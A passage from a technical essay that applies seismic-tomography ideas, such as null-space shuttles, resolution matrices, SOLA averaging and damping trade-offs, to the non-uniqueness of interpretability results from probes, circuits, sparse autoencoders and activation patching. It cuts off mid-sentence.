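Both recipes rely on linearity. When the forward model is nonlinear, the acceptable answers no longer form a flat space, and a direction that is safe at one point may spoil the fit further along. Fichtner and Zunino (2019), in *Hamiltonian Nullspace Shuttles*, borrow an idea from mechanics to handle this. They treat the whole model as a particle rolling over a landscape whose height is the misfit $\chi$, and start it near the lowest point with a kinetic energy equal to the tolerance $\varepsilon$. Because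 total energy is conserved,

$$\chi(m) + K = \chi(\hat m) + \varepsilon ,$$

where $\hat m$ is the starting model and $K$ the kinetic energy. $K$ can't be negative, so the misfit never exceeds its starting value by more than $\varepsilon$, and every model the particle passes through is acceptable. The direction of the first push determines which feature the particle tries to add.

Fichtner and Zunino tried to add an ellipse to two models. In a travel-time model with 2,800 unknown velocities and 72 artificial measurements, the ellipse appeared clearly while the fit stayed within tolerance. In a map of magnetisation with 1,760 cells and 440 measurements, the ellipse was hardly visible at any point on the path. This indicates that the data rule out a feature of that shape, even though the map has four times as many unknowns as measurements.

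A researcher could do the same with a probe, although this is a derivation from inverse theory and not an established interpretability method. To learn whether the data require the probe to respond to formatting, the researcher first estimates a formatting direction $u$ from pairs of prompts that differ only in their layout. The next step is to look for the smallest and the largest response to formatting among all the probes that fit about equally well:

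$$\min_{\beta'} \text{ and } \max_{\beta'} \; u^\top \beta' \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(\beta') \le L(\beta) + \varepsilon, \quad \lVert \beta' \rVert \le B .$$

$L$ is the error on the labelled data, without any penalty on the weights. The bound $B$ is necessary because a probe could otherwise move arbitrarily far along an exact null direction. If the range of $u^\top\beta$ runs from a strong response to none, the original probe's value reflects the fitting procedure more than the labelled data. Adding the paired prompts to the training set, each labelled for suspicion, would then narrow the range.

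### Many circuits for one behaviour

Explanations of a network's computation are often discrete, such as the claim that certain neurons implement certain logical steps. A shuttle can't move continuously from one such explanation to another, but in a small enough network a computer can list them all. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) does this for small multilayer perceptrons that compute logic gates. Its main example is XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could compute XOR as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A", and many longer formulas are equivalent.

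Méloux and colleagues study the two strategies that researchers use to find such explanations. In the "where-then-what" strategy, a researcher first looks for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour on its own, and then works out what its neurons compute. Méloux and colleagues tested every possible circuit in an XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons, and listed every consistent way to read the neurons of each error-free circuit as logic gates. They found 85 error-free circuits with an average of 535.8 readings each, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

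The "what-then-where" strategy starts with a candidate algorithm and searches for the neurons that carry its intermediate steps. Researchers test the match with activation patching, checking that the output changes as the algorithm predicts when they patch those neurons. Méloux and colleagues tried only two candidate algorithms in the same network. Both passed every intervention, and together they fitted the network in 159 different ways.

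As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 for where-then-what and from 8 to 3,700 for what-then-where. Under 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one what-then-where explanation, and none had exactly one reading of one circuit. Selecting the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two different sets of neurons as two explanations, and two circuits can differ by a single connection, so the total of 45,500 doesn't mean 45,500 distinct ideas about how the network computes XOR. But in the larger networks they skipped the biggest circuits to save computation, so those counts are too low.

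It is also unclear how far the result extends to language models. A network that computes one gate has only four input combinations to get right, apart from small added noise, so many different circuits can do the job. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on up to four gates at once, the number of explanations fell with each added gate. A language model has far more to do, which could reduce the number further, but it also has far more components, which could increase it. In the study's one more realistic test, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone of an image classifier that tells handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why it would.

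### Too little evidence or too many mechanisms

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons why several explanations can fit. Underspecification occurs when the data are too weak to tell apart explanations with different claims, as with the probes for suspicion and formatting. It mainly affects methods that predict, such as probes and SAEs. Overdetermination occurs when the network itself contains several mechanisms, each sufficient to produce the behaviour. It mainly affects methods that intervene, because removing one mechanism may not change the behaviour if another still produces it.

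The paper gives a minimal example of overdetermination. A network copies its input $X$, which is 0 or 1, to two internal nodes, $A$ and $B$. It outputs 1 if either node is 1, so the output always equals $X$. If we test candidate circuits by setting the excluded nodes to zero, the circuit with only $A$ reproduces every output, and so do the circuit with only $B$ and the circuit with both. Preferring smaller circuits rules out the circuit with both nodes, which is the complete description, and leaves no basis for choosing between the other two, because $A$ and $B$ are interchangeable.

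Interventions can identify the correct circuit when the preference fails to. When $A$ is set to 1 while the input is 0, the real network outputs 1, but the circuit with only $B$ still predicts 0. Setting $B$ to 1 rules out the circuit with only $A$ in the same way, which leaves only the circuit with both nodes.

For overdetermination, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends testing the network further, usually through more targeted interventions. If some explanation fits every result exactly, adding tests can only shrink the set of explanations that fit. In large networks, it is hard to know which interventions to add, because a backup mechanism may operate only in some contexts. For underspecification, the paper recommends restricting the explanations a method can return, for instance by limiting a probe's capacity or requiring a sparse answer.

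A restriction produces a single answer without adding evidence. In the three-head example, a researcher can get a unique answer by requiring as few active heads as possible, which gives (3, 0, 0), or by measuring $x_1 + x_3$. If the true effects are (2, 1, −1), the measurement leads to the right answer and the restriction to a wrong one. A restriction therefore needs a separate justification, and running another experiment, where possible, is usually the better remedy for underspecification too. When a researcher has no justification for a restriction and can't run another experiment, the paper recommends reporting the whole set of explanations that fit.

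### When sparsity makes a dictionary unique

SAEs depend on a restriction of this kind, the assumption that only a few features are active at once. Under some conditions, this assumption is enough to determine the coefficients. Suppose first that the dictionary $D$ is known, and that two different lists of coefficients, each with at most $s$ nonzero entries, rebuild the same activation. Their difference has at most $2s$ nonzero entries and lies in the null space of $D$. So if every nonzero vector in the null space has more than $2s$ nonzero entries, the sparse answer is unique. In the three-head example, (1, −1, 1) has three nonzero entries, so (3, 0, 0) is the only answer with one active head. If two heads may be active, (0, 3, −3) fits as well.

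Levine gives a stronger condition under which the answer can also be found efficiently. If $D$ changes the squared length of every vector with up to $2s$ nonzero entries by a factor between $1 - \delta$ and $1 + \delta$, with $\delta < 1/\sqrt{2}$, then minimising the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, while still reproducing the activation, recovers the true coefficients exactly. A random dictionary with $m$ entries very probably satisfies this condition once the number of activation dimensions exceeds a constant multiple of $s \log(m/s)$. A network could therefore in principle store far more features than it has dimensions and still keep them separable.

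An SAE also has to learn the dictionary. According to Levine, classical results show that the activations determine the dictionary, up to the order and scale of its entries, if the coefficients are exactly sparse and the combinations of active features are varied enough. Real activations break these conditions because features occur together. If two features are always active at equal strength, the activations contain only the sum of their directions, and one merged entry explains the data as well as two separate ones. In September 2026, Levine listed as an open problem how much features can co-occur before an SAE merges them.

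Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, solved a simplified SAE exactly and found that it recovers all the true features only when they are extremely sparse. Their proof concerns the limit in which almost every activation contains at most one active feature. Outside that limit, the SAE may report features as too weak or miss them altogether. In one of their examples, three features have the strengths (0.5, 1.0, 0.8), and the network stores the second and third in opposite directions:

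$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 1.0 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 0.2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The SAE's estimate is (0.5, 0.2, 0), which gives the strongest feature a fifth of its true strength and the third a strength of zero. But the estimated strengths produce exactly the same activation as the true ones, because the difference between them, (0, 0.8, 0.8), lies in the null space of the matrix. No method could recover the true strengths from this activation alone, so a better SAE wouldn't help.

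Another example from Cui and colleagues does show a fault in the method. Three features point in directions 120 degrees apart and have strengths (0.7, 0.5, 0.3). The null space contains (1, 1, 1), so (0.4, 0.2, 0) gives the same activation, and a good sparse method would return it. The SAE returns (0.3, 0, 0), which doesn't reproduce the activation. Their SAE is simpler than most in use, with one matrix as both encoder and decoder, no bias and no sparsity penalty. Their exact solution doesn't apply to every SAE, but an ambiguity in the activation itself affects all of them.

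Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, studies which features an optimal dictionary can contain, without assuming anything about how the true features arise. The paper shows that no feature in such a dictionary can be active only when another one is. Suppose a network stores "labrador" and "dog" as two perpendicular directions of length 1, both with strength 1 whenever the text mentions a labrador. For a dictionary with those two entries, the sparsity penalty on such a text is proportional to 1 + 1 = 2. A dictionary with a single entry pointing halfway between them rebuilds the same activation with a coefficient of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, so its penalty is lower. Training therefore tends to produce a "labrador" entry that includes the general idea of a dog, and a "dog" entry that is inactive for labradors.

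Researchers have seen both of these patterns in real SAEs. Dorrell's result means they aren't evidence against a hierarchy of concepts in the network, because the training objective would produce them with or without one. Dorrell also tested the condition on an SAE for a middle layer of the small language model GPT-2, and found no violations among about 14 million pairs of features on the kind of text used in training. Violations did appear on code and on French and German text, so they can be a sign that a dictionary no longer suits the data.

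### What the acceptable answers have in common

A non-unique readout can still be useful, because explanations that disagree in some respects may agree on the point that matters. Méloux and colleagues raise a similar point, that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation, provided the one they have works for that purpose. Seismologists use the idea more specifically, by looking for properties that all the acceptable models share.

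De Wit and colleagues applied their shuttle to a global model built from more than ten million travel times. They allowed the typical misfit, 1.46 seconds, to change by 0.1 seconds, their estimate of the uncertainty in the data. Within that tolerance, the average strength of the velocity anomalies ranged from 0.2 to 0.6 per cent in the lowermost mantle and from 0.3 to 1.3 per cent in the upper mantle. They concluded that the strength of the anomalies in such models is not enough on its own to derive meaningful temperatures.

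Anomalies often kept their sign even though their strength changed. De Wit and colleagues suggest treating a structure as robust only if it stays fast, or stays slow, across the whole range. The fast regions in the lower mantle that many geologists interpret as sunken plates passed this test. The slow regions beneath Hawaii, Iceland and Africa passed it to varying degrees. However, de Wit and colleagues varied the model along only one line, by adding multiples of its own null-space part, so a structure that passes could still change sign in some other acceptable model.

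The same test applies to the heads and circuits above. Head 1's effect fails it, since setting $t = -4$ makes the effect negative, while the difference between heads 1 and 3 is 3 in every solution. In the network that copies its input to $A$ and $B$, every circuit that reproduces the outputs contains at least one of $A$ and $B$, but neither node is in all of these circuits. Without further interventions, a researcher can still report that the behaviour depends on $A$ or $B$ without choosing between them.

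## Measuring how far the readout blurs and mixes

If an inversion method is linear, a researcher can calculate how its answer relates to the true structure without knowing that structure. The result is the resolution matrix $R$, which shows how much of each real effect the method recovers in the right place and where the rest appears. De Wit and colleagues used $R$ to move a mantle model along its null space.

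### The resolution matrix

Seismologists often choose the model $m$ that minimises

$$\lVert d - Lm \rVert^2 + \varepsilon \lVert m \rVert^2 .$$

The first term is the misfit to the measured delays $d$. The second penalises large slowness anomalies, and the damping factor $\varepsilon$ sets its weight. Setting the derivative with respect to $m$ to zero gives $(L^\top L + \varepsilon I)\,\hat m = L^\top d$, so the estimate is

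$$\hat m = (L^\top L + \varepsilon I)^{-1} L^\top d .$$

To find out how good such an estimate is, Fichtner and colleagues suppose that a known structure $m_{\text{true}}$ produced the data without any error, so that $d = L\,m_{\text{true}}$. Substituting this into the estimate gives

$$\hat m = R\, m_{\text{true}}, \qquad R = (L^\top L + \varepsilon I)^{-1} L^\top L .$$

For a perfect method, $R$ would be the identity matrix. The formula for $R$ contains the ray paths and the damping but not the measured delays, so seismologists can calculate $R$ before measuring any delays. Errors in real data add a separate term to $\hat m$ that $R$ doesn't describe.

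In the example with three attention heads, one measurement pushes heads 1 and 2 together and the other pushes heads 2 and 3. The measurement matrix has the rows (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). As the damping shrinks to zero, the method returns the shortest answer that fits, and

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 2/3 & 1/3 & -1/3 \\ 1/3 & 2/3 & 1/3 \\ -1/3 & 1/3 & 2/3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If only head 1 has an effect and the true effects are (3, 0, 0), the method reports (2, 1, −1). It spreads one real effect across all three heads, and head 3's reported effect is negative, so it can't be a weaker copy of head 1's. The method would also report (2, 1, −1) if the true effects were (0, 3, −3).

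Each column of $R$ is a point-spread function, the estimate that the method would return if the true structure were a single isolated element of size 1. The first column, (2/3, 1/3, −1/3), shows where a real effect of head 1 ends up. Each row is an averaging kernel, the list of weights with which the true values enter one estimate. The first row shows that the number reported for head 1 is really

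$$\hat x_1 = \tfrac{2}{3} x_1 + \tfrac{1}{3} x_2 - \tfrac{1}{3} x_3 .$$

A researcher can use the row for head 1 to see which heads could have produced a large estimate there, and the column to see whether a real effect of head 1 might be creating false effects at other heads.

The weights in a row don't have to add up to 1. Here they add up to 2/3, 4/3 and 2/3, so if every head had an effect of 3, the method would return (2, 4, 2) and head 2 would look twice as important as the others.

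The diagonal entries show how much of each head's own effect reaches its own estimate. They add up to 2 because the diagonal of an undamped $R$ sums to the number of independent measurements. This sum gives a quick check on any patching study. When Erramilli took 12 measurements of 32 components, a linear method without damping could have had an average diagonal entry of at most 12/32, or 0.375, so on average it would have returned little more than a third of a component's own effect. Erramilli judges each map by its predictions for new masks and doesn't calculate $R$, but this limit helps explain why ridge regression, another name for damped least squares, needed 32 measurements in that study. The sparse method that worked with 12 is nonlinear, so no single $R$ describes it.

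### Leakage between parameters

An off-diagonal entry $R_{ij}$ is how much of component $j$'s true effect leaks into the estimate for component $i$. Leakage is worst when an experiment always changes two components together. As Erramilli points out, such components have identical columns in the measurement matrix, so no algorithm can determine which of them caused the response. Undamped least squares splits the effect equally between them, so true effects of (3, 0) become (1.5, 1.5). If the researcher also includes a term for the interaction between the two, and each push is either fully on or off, that term has the same column too. A pure interaction of 3 then becomes three effects of 1, two of them assigned to components that have no effect by themselves.

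In the three-head example, the rows of $R$ are the same as its columns. This always happens when one damping factor applies equally to every unknown, but not in general. Suppose that the only measurement is $x_1 + x_2$ and the researcher damps $x_1$ but not $x_2$. With a damping factor of 1,

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first row shows that the estimate for component 1 is zero whatever the true effects are. The first column shows that a real effect of component 1 appears in full in the estimate for component 2. A reader could not detect this error from the estimate for component 2.

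Soldati and Boschi (2005), in *The resolution of whole Earth seismic tomographic models*, found this kind of leakage in images of the deep Earth. Several groups had mapped the hills and valleys of the core's surface, but maps made from waves that reflect off the core disagreed with maps made from waves that pass through it. Soldati and Boschi calculated $R$ for a joint inversion that estimated wave speeds in the mantle and outer core and the shape of the boundary between them. When they damped the boundary's shape more strongly, its signal leaked into the mantle and outer core, and degraded the image of the outer core most. The mantle image was robust, but they concluded that mapping the core and its surface this way was inherently unstable.

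They prefer $R$ to the usual test of whether an inversion can recover a checkerboard, because a checkerboard is only one input and $R$ gives the output for every possible input. But $R$ takes a lot of computation, so they had to switch from their earlier models, with about 43,000 unknowns, to a coarser description with about 10,500. Even then, $R$ has 110 million entries.

### Choosing the average first

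Damped least squares finds an answer that fits the data, and the averaging kernels follow from that choice. In the late 1960s, the geophysicists George Backus and Freeman Gilbert proposed designing the averaging kernels first. A limited set of measurements generally can't determine the Earth's properties at a point, but it may determine their average over a region around the point. The researcher therefore looks for a combination of measurements whose averaging kernel is concentrated near that point, and reports the average with an error bar.

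The modern form is called SOLA, for "subtractive optimally localised averages". Helioseismologists, who study the interior of the Sun through its vibrations, developed it in the 1990s, and seismologists later adapted it to the mantle. The estimate for location $k$ is a weighted sum of the data, $\hat m_k = \sum_i g_i d_i$, and its averaging kernel is $R_{kj} = \sum_i g_i L_{ij}$. For cells of equal size, SOLA chooses the weights $g_i$ that minimise

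$$\sum_j \left( R_{kj} - T_{kj} \right)^2 + \eta^2 \sum_i g_i^2 \sigma_i^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j R_{kj} = 1 .$$

The target kernel $T_k$ is a compact blob that the researcher specifies in advance. The second sum is the variance in the estimate due to measurement errors $\sigma_i$, and $\eta$ sets how much weight it gets. Smaller kernels give larger error bars because fewer data contribute to each average. The constraint makes the estimate a true weighted average, which prevents the kind of distortion that turned (3, 3, 3) into (2, 4, 2).

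Latallerie, Zaroli and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards surface-wave tomography with 3D resolution and uncertainty* that SOLA's optimisation doesn't use the measured data, and that a researcher can solve for a few locations of interest without solving for the rest. Because the kernel is part of what SOLA optimises, the method can also be set up to reduce cross-talk, the leakage of one physical quantity into the estimate of another. *Comparison of time-distance inversion methods applied to SDO/HMI Dopplergrams* (2019) describes this as an advantage over regularised least squares in solar work.

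For example, two published models disagree about the mantle near Hawaii, with one showing slow wave speeds at 200 km depth and the other showing fast ones. In *Analysis of tomographic models using resolution and uncertainties*, Latallerie, Zaroli and colleagues (2022) applied SOLA to measurements of average wave speed along about 15,000 paths across the Pacific. Northeast of Hawaii, most paths run from northeast to southwest. When the settings favoured small error bars, the averaging kernels stretched out in the same direction, so an anomaly in the image could come from rock far along the path. With settings that gave more compact kernels, they found a slow region northeast of Hawaii at about 200 km and judged that the data resolved it.

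The error bars in such a study are only as reliable as the data uncertainties used to compute them. Latallerie and colleagues first estimated these uncertainties from the scatter between neighbouring paths, which misses any error that affects all the neighbours alike. An existing model misfitted the data by more than these uncertainties allowed, so they increased the uncertainties until the misfit was as expected. In a simulation in their 2025 paper, they found that errors from simplified wave physics can be much larger than measurement errors.

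### A local average for attention heads

SOLA's equations apply to any linear measurements, so a researcher could use them for patching. The example here is a derivation, not an established interpretability method. Suppose each of the two measurements on the three heads has a standard error of 0.2. These measurements can't closely match the target "head 1 alone". The closest kernel whose weights add up to 1 is (3/4, 1/2, −1/4), which gives an estimate of 2.25 ± 0.16. The small error bar is misleading if a reader takes this estimate as head 1's effect, because it also includes half of head 2's effect and subtracts a quarter of head 3's. Latallerie and colleagues treat strong negative weights as a sign of a badly chosen target.

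A better target is the average of heads 1 and 2. Halving the first measurement gives exactly this average, with kernel (1/2, 1/2, 0) and value 1.5 ± 0.1. The resulting interpretability claim would be: "On these prompts, the average effect of heads 1 and 2 on the score is 1.5 ± 0.1 per unit push. Head 3 has no weight in this average, and the measurements do not separate head 1 from head 2." This claim follows from the data if the responses are linear.

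Choosing which parts to group takes more thought in a network than in the Earth. Neighbouring pieces of mantle usually resemble each other, so their average is meaningful. Two heads in the same layer may do unrelated jobs, and if one raises the score by 3 while the other lowers it by 3, their average effect is zero even though both matter. A researcher therefore needs a reason to group the heads, such as evidence that they read from the same token. The error bar also has to cover more than the variation between prompts. If the response isn't proportional to the size of the push, the estimate can be biased, and averaging over more prompts will shrink the error bar without removing the bias. Simplified wave physics causes the equivalent problem in seismic tomography.

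### When the matrix is too large

Calculating $R$ for a few hundred components is easy. But if a researcher studies 1,000 components and all their pairs, there are about 500,000 unknowns, and $R$ has about 250 billion entries. Seismologists work on problems of similar size and often estimate selected properties of $R$ instead, by running the method on random test structures.

Let $z$ be a test structure whose entries are each +1 or −1 at random. The researcher calculates the data that $z$ would produce and inverts them, which gives $Rz$ without ever writing down $R$. Multiplying the output for component $i$ by the input for the same component gives

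$$z_i (Rz)_i = R_{ii} + \sum_{j \ne i} R_{ij}\, z_i z_j .$$

The products $z_i z_j$ are as likely to be negative as positive, so they average toward zero over many test structures, leaving the diagonal entry $R_{ii}$. For head 1 in the three-head example, the test structure (1, 1, −1) gives 4/3, both (1, 1, 1) and (−1, 1, 1) give 2/3, and (1, −1, 1), which lies in the null space, gives 0. The average of the four is the correct value, 2/3, but a single test structure can give an estimate as far off as 0 or 4/3. Averaging the product of the output for $i$ and the input for another component $j$ estimates the leakage $R_{ij}$ in the same way.

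To measure how far an imaging method blurs, seismologists give it random input and compare the output at neighbouring locations. The input has no pattern from one cell to the next, so any smoothness in the output comes from the method. The distance over which the output stays similar estimates the resolution length. *Resolution tests revisited* (Trampert, Fichtner and Ritsema, 2013) gets average horizontal and vertical resolution lengths from a single random input. *Resolution analysis by random probing* (Fichtner, Žukauskaitė and van Leeuwen, 2015) reports that about five random models are enough to map how resolution varies with position and direction, and to measure leakage between physical parameters.

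The shortcut fails when $R$ puts structure in the wrong place. Suppose a method reports every component's effect at full strength but under another component's name. The output would be just as rough as the random input, so the resolution length would look perfect. Trampert and colleagues therefore require $R$ to be diagonally dominant, meaning most of each effect stays where it belongs, and they test this by correlating the input with the output. In this example, the correlation would be about zero.

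Resolution lengths also assume that the unknowns have neighbours. Heads and neurons are numbered arbitrarily, so similar outputs for heads 5 and 6 don't indicate a blur. The estimates of diagonal entries and leakage still work because they don't use the order, but they do require a linear method. A random test in which all 32 components are active would underrate a sparse method that returns at most four. The method would do very badly on that test, but it might recover four strong effects almost perfectly.

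Even a complete set of kernels is hard to use, because nobody can look through thousands of them. Freissler, Schuberth and Zaroli (2024), in *A concept for the global assessment of tomographic resolution and uncertainty*, fit a three-dimensional bell curve to each averaging kernel and use its widths as resolution lengths. They treat these lengths as reliable only if the kernel is concentrated within the bell curve. Without this check, a kernel whose centre fits the curve but which has long tails would be mistaken for a well-localised one.

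### The resolution of a linear probe

A probe fitted by ridge regression has an exact resolution matrix. In the probe's equation, $c = H\beta$, the activations $H$ take the place of the ray lengths $L$, so

$$\hat\beta = (H^\top H + \varepsilon I)^{-1} H^\top c, \qquad R = (H^\top H + \varepsilon I)^{-1} H^\top H .$$

The formula is standard regression theory, although interpretability researchers don't usually report it with a probe. It becomes simple in the directions that are eigenvectors of $H^\top H$. Suppose that $v$ is one of them, with length 1 and eigenvalue $\lambda$, so that $H^\top H v = \lambda v$. Then

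$$R v = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \varepsilon}\, v .$$

The eigenvalue $\lambda = \lVert Hv \rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared components of the training activations along $v$, taken over all the sentences, so it measures how much the activations extend in that direction. With $\varepsilon = 10$, the fit recovers 0.99 of the true weight in a direction with $\lambda = 1000$, 0.5 where $\lambda = 10$, and 0.01 where $\lambda = 0.1$. Where $\lambda = 0$, the direction is in the null space and the fit recovers nothing.

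If the true rule has a weight of 1 in each of those three directions and the labels contain no errors, the fitted weights are 0.99, 0.5 and 0.01, and the fitted direction is 39 degrees from the true one. The squared error on the training sentences is still only 0.3 per cent of the sum of the squared labels, because nearly all of the variation is along the first direction. A probe can therefore make very accurate predictions even when its direction is far from the concept's.

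$R$ also describes the earlier problem of telling suspicion from formatting. There, the entry $a$ (the prompt looks like a test to the model) equals the entry $b$ (the prompt has a benchmark's format) in every training prompt. With negligible damping, all four entries of $R$ for $a$ and $b$ are 1/2. If the correct rule uses only $a$, with weights (1, 0), the fit returns (1/2, 1/2). On a benchmark-style prompt that the model represents as a real request, the probe then gives 0.5 instead of the correct 0. The researcher could have detected this mixing before labelling any prompts, because $R$ depends on the activations and not on the labels.

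These results rest on some assumptions:

- The label is a linear function of the activation plus an error unrelated to it, so that there is a true $\beta$ to recover. If the real relation is curved, $R$ describes only its linear part.
- The researcher fixes $\varepsilon$ in advance. Choosing it from the labels, as most software does, makes the estimate a nonlinear function of them.
- The penalty treats every entry of the activation alike. Rescaling the entries first changes $H$ and therefore $R$, so the calculation has to use the rescaled activations. If the probe has an intercept without a penalty, it also has to use activations with their mean subtracted.

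Many researchers use logistic probes, which predict a probability $p$ that the label is positive. No single $R$ applies to these, because the response depends on the solution. Near a fitted probe, however, a small change in the true weights changes the estimate by approximately

$$R_{\text{local}} = (H^\top W H + \varepsilon I)^{-1} H^\top W H ,$$

if the penalty is $\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\lVert\beta\rVert^2$. $W$ is a diagonal matrix that gives each sentence the weight $p(1-p)$. A sentence on which the probe is undecided, with $p = 0.5$, has a weight of 0.25, whereas one with $p = 0.99$ has a weight of about 0.01. Confident predictions therefore add little information about the weights. In the direction where $\lambda$ was 1000, recovery would fall from 0.99 to 0.96 if the probe were undecided on every sentence, and to about 0.5 if every prediction were at 99 per cent confidence. When the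 labels are perfectly separable, as they often are with thousands of activation entries and a few hundred sentences, an unpenalised logistic fit has no finite solution at all. The penalty alone then determines how long the probe vector is.

### Measuring the response of a nonlinear readout

A typical SAE computes its coefficients from an activation $h$ as $z = \rho(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}})$, where $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$ are the encoder's trained weights and offsets. *SplInterp* (2025) lists the usual choices for $\rho$: ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, JumpReLU, which sets every value up to a threshold to zero, and TopK, which keeps only the $K$ largest values. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that $\rho$ is the encoder's only nonlinearity. So, as *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) shows, the coefficients are a linear function of the activation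 plus a constant as long as the set of active entries stays the same.

Within such a region, adding a direction $u$ at size $\alpha$ changes an active entry $i$ by $\alpha\, w_i^\top u$, where $w_i$ is that entry's row of the encoder. If $u$ is the dictionary direction $d_j$ of another active entry, the change per unit of $\alpha$ is $w_i^\top d_j$. These products form a local resolution matrix for the SAE. Outside the region, the products no longer apply, so the researcher has to measure the response.

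A point-spread test measures how far the readout blurs and mixes. The researcher adds a known direction to a real activation at several sizes $\alpha$, runs the SAE each time, and records every coefficient that changes, including those with unrelated labels. In an invented example, the values before ReLU are $-0.4 + 0.5\alpha$ for the coefficient that should respond and $0.9 - 0.3\alpha$ for one labeled as an unrelated concept.

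| Size $\alpha$ of the added direction | Intended entry | Unrelated entry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0 |

Testing only at size 0.5 would suggest that the SAE can't detect the concept, although the added direction does affect the unrelated entry. At size 4 the intended entry responds strongly, but the other concept no longer appears in the readout. With JumpReLU the intended entry would jump from zero to a value above the threshold. With TopK an entry can disappear even if the added direction doesn't affect it directly, because a stronger entry takes its place among the $K$ largest.

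The direction should be added to a real activation, because an SAE can decompose a direction incorrectly when given it alone. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) examines steering vectors, which researchers make by subtracting the activations for one set of prompts from those for a contrasting set. These vectors are much shorter than ordinary activations. Scaling them up doesn't solve the problem, because the subtraction also removes components that activations contain whatever the input, so the result is still unlike anything in the SAE's training data.

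One such test gives the equivalent of a column of $R$. To get the equivalent of a row, the researcher adds many different directions in turn and watches a single entry. This shows what else can activate an entry labelled "suspects a test". The test needs only inputs and outputs, so it works on encoders that take several steps, such as the one *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* proposes. It could also work on a verbaliser, but the output there is text that may vary from run to run, so the researcher would generate many explanations at each size and count how often each claim appears.

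Seismologists can do something comparable for nonlinear inversions by calculating local point-spread functions from the curvature of the misfit around the final model. Freissler and colleagues report that global studies have so far done this only at a few locations.

All these results are local because a different prompt activates a different set of entries. The researcher therefore has to repeat the test on activations from the kind of prompt the claim is about, and report how much the response varies. The size of the push matters for patching too. Erramilli calculated component effects from gradients, which describe infinitely small pushes, and used them to predict the response to larger ones. The average $R^2$ was 0.943 for pushes of size 5 but 0.818 for size 8, where the network's response had begun to level off.

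The response can also change when another part of the network changes. Erramilli studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Alice gave a book to", where the right answer is Bob. Three attention heads are mainly responsible for producing Bob's name, and eight others act as backups. Removing the backups lowered the margin in favour of the right name by 0.35 when the rest of the model was intact, and by 1.41 when the three main heads had already been removed.

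## Choosing the regularisation and seeing what it put into the result

A damped inversion has two sources of error. Measurement errors carry over into the estimate, and the damping pulls the estimate away from the truth even when the measurements are perfect. Stronger damping reduces the first error and increases the second. *Nonlinear regularization techniques for seismic tomography* (Loris, Douma and colleagues, 2008) points out that this replaces random error with systematic error, which helps only if the researcher has a good reason for the preference the damping imposes.

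### The trade-off curve

In the three-head example, pushing heads 1 and 2 together raised the score by 3, and pushing heads 2 and 3 together left it unchanged. Suppose these measurements, $d_1$ and $d_2$, have independent errors with variance $\sigma^2$. With negligible damping, the estimate for head 1 is $\tfrac23 d_1 - \tfrac13 d_2$, so its noise variance is $(\tfrac49 + \tfrac19)\sigma^2 = 0.56\sigma^2$. With a damping factor of $\varepsilon = 1$, the estimate is $\tfrac38 d_1 - \tfrac18 d_2$ and the variance falls to $0.16\sigma^2$. But the damping also lowers head 1's diagonal entry in the resolution matrix, which is the share of its own effect that reaches its estimate, from 0.67 to 0.38. The damping alone changes the three estimates from (2, 1, −1) to (1.125, 0.75, −0.375).

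| Damping $\varepsilon$ | Estimate for head 1 | Diagonal resolution | Noise variance | Sum of squared misfits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 2.00 | 0.67 | $0.56\sigma^2$ | 0 |
| 0.14 | 1.79 | 0.60 | $0.44\sigma^2$ | 0.08 |
| 1 | 1.13 | 0.38 | $0.16\sigma^2$ | 1.41 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.08 | $0.007\sigma^2$ | 6.4 |

Plotting the resolution against the variance gives a trade-off curve. The last row shows why reporting an error bar without the resolution is misleading. If each measurement has a standard error of 0.2, the estimate for head 1 is 0.25 ± 0.02. The error bar is small because of the damping, and the method would return the same estimate even if head 1's true effect were 3.

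### Using the noise to set the damping

The curve doesn't show which point to choose. Tomography has a rule for this, which uses the misfit divided by the size of the measurement errors:

$$\chi = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(d_i - d_i^{\text{est}}\right)^2 .$$

Here $d_i^{\text{est}}$ is the value that the estimated model predicts for measurement $i$. If the model is right, its predictions should differ from the measurements by about the size of the errors, so each of the $N$ terms contributes about 1 and $\chi \approx N$. Fichtner and colleagues give the example of travel times with errors of about 0.1 seconds. A model that matches them to within 0.01 seconds is fitting noise, while one that misses by a second fails to fit real information in the data.

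With a standard error of 0.2, the two head measurements should have a sum of squared misfits of about 2 × 0.04 = 0.08, which a damping factor of 0.14 produces. A factor of 1 fits far too poorly, giving $\chi = 35$ against a target of $N = 2$. The target is very rough here because $\chi$ typically varies by about $\sqrt{2N}$, which is also 2. With a million independent measurements, the variation would be only 0.14 per cent of $N$.

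The rule needs an independent estimate of $\sigma$. If a researcher sets $\sigma$ from the misfit of the chosen model, any damping factor can meet the target.

### How hard to push

In patching, the researcher can estimate the noise by repeating a measurement on new prompts, but the error also depends on the size of the push. Erramilli bounds the error for a whole set of masks by

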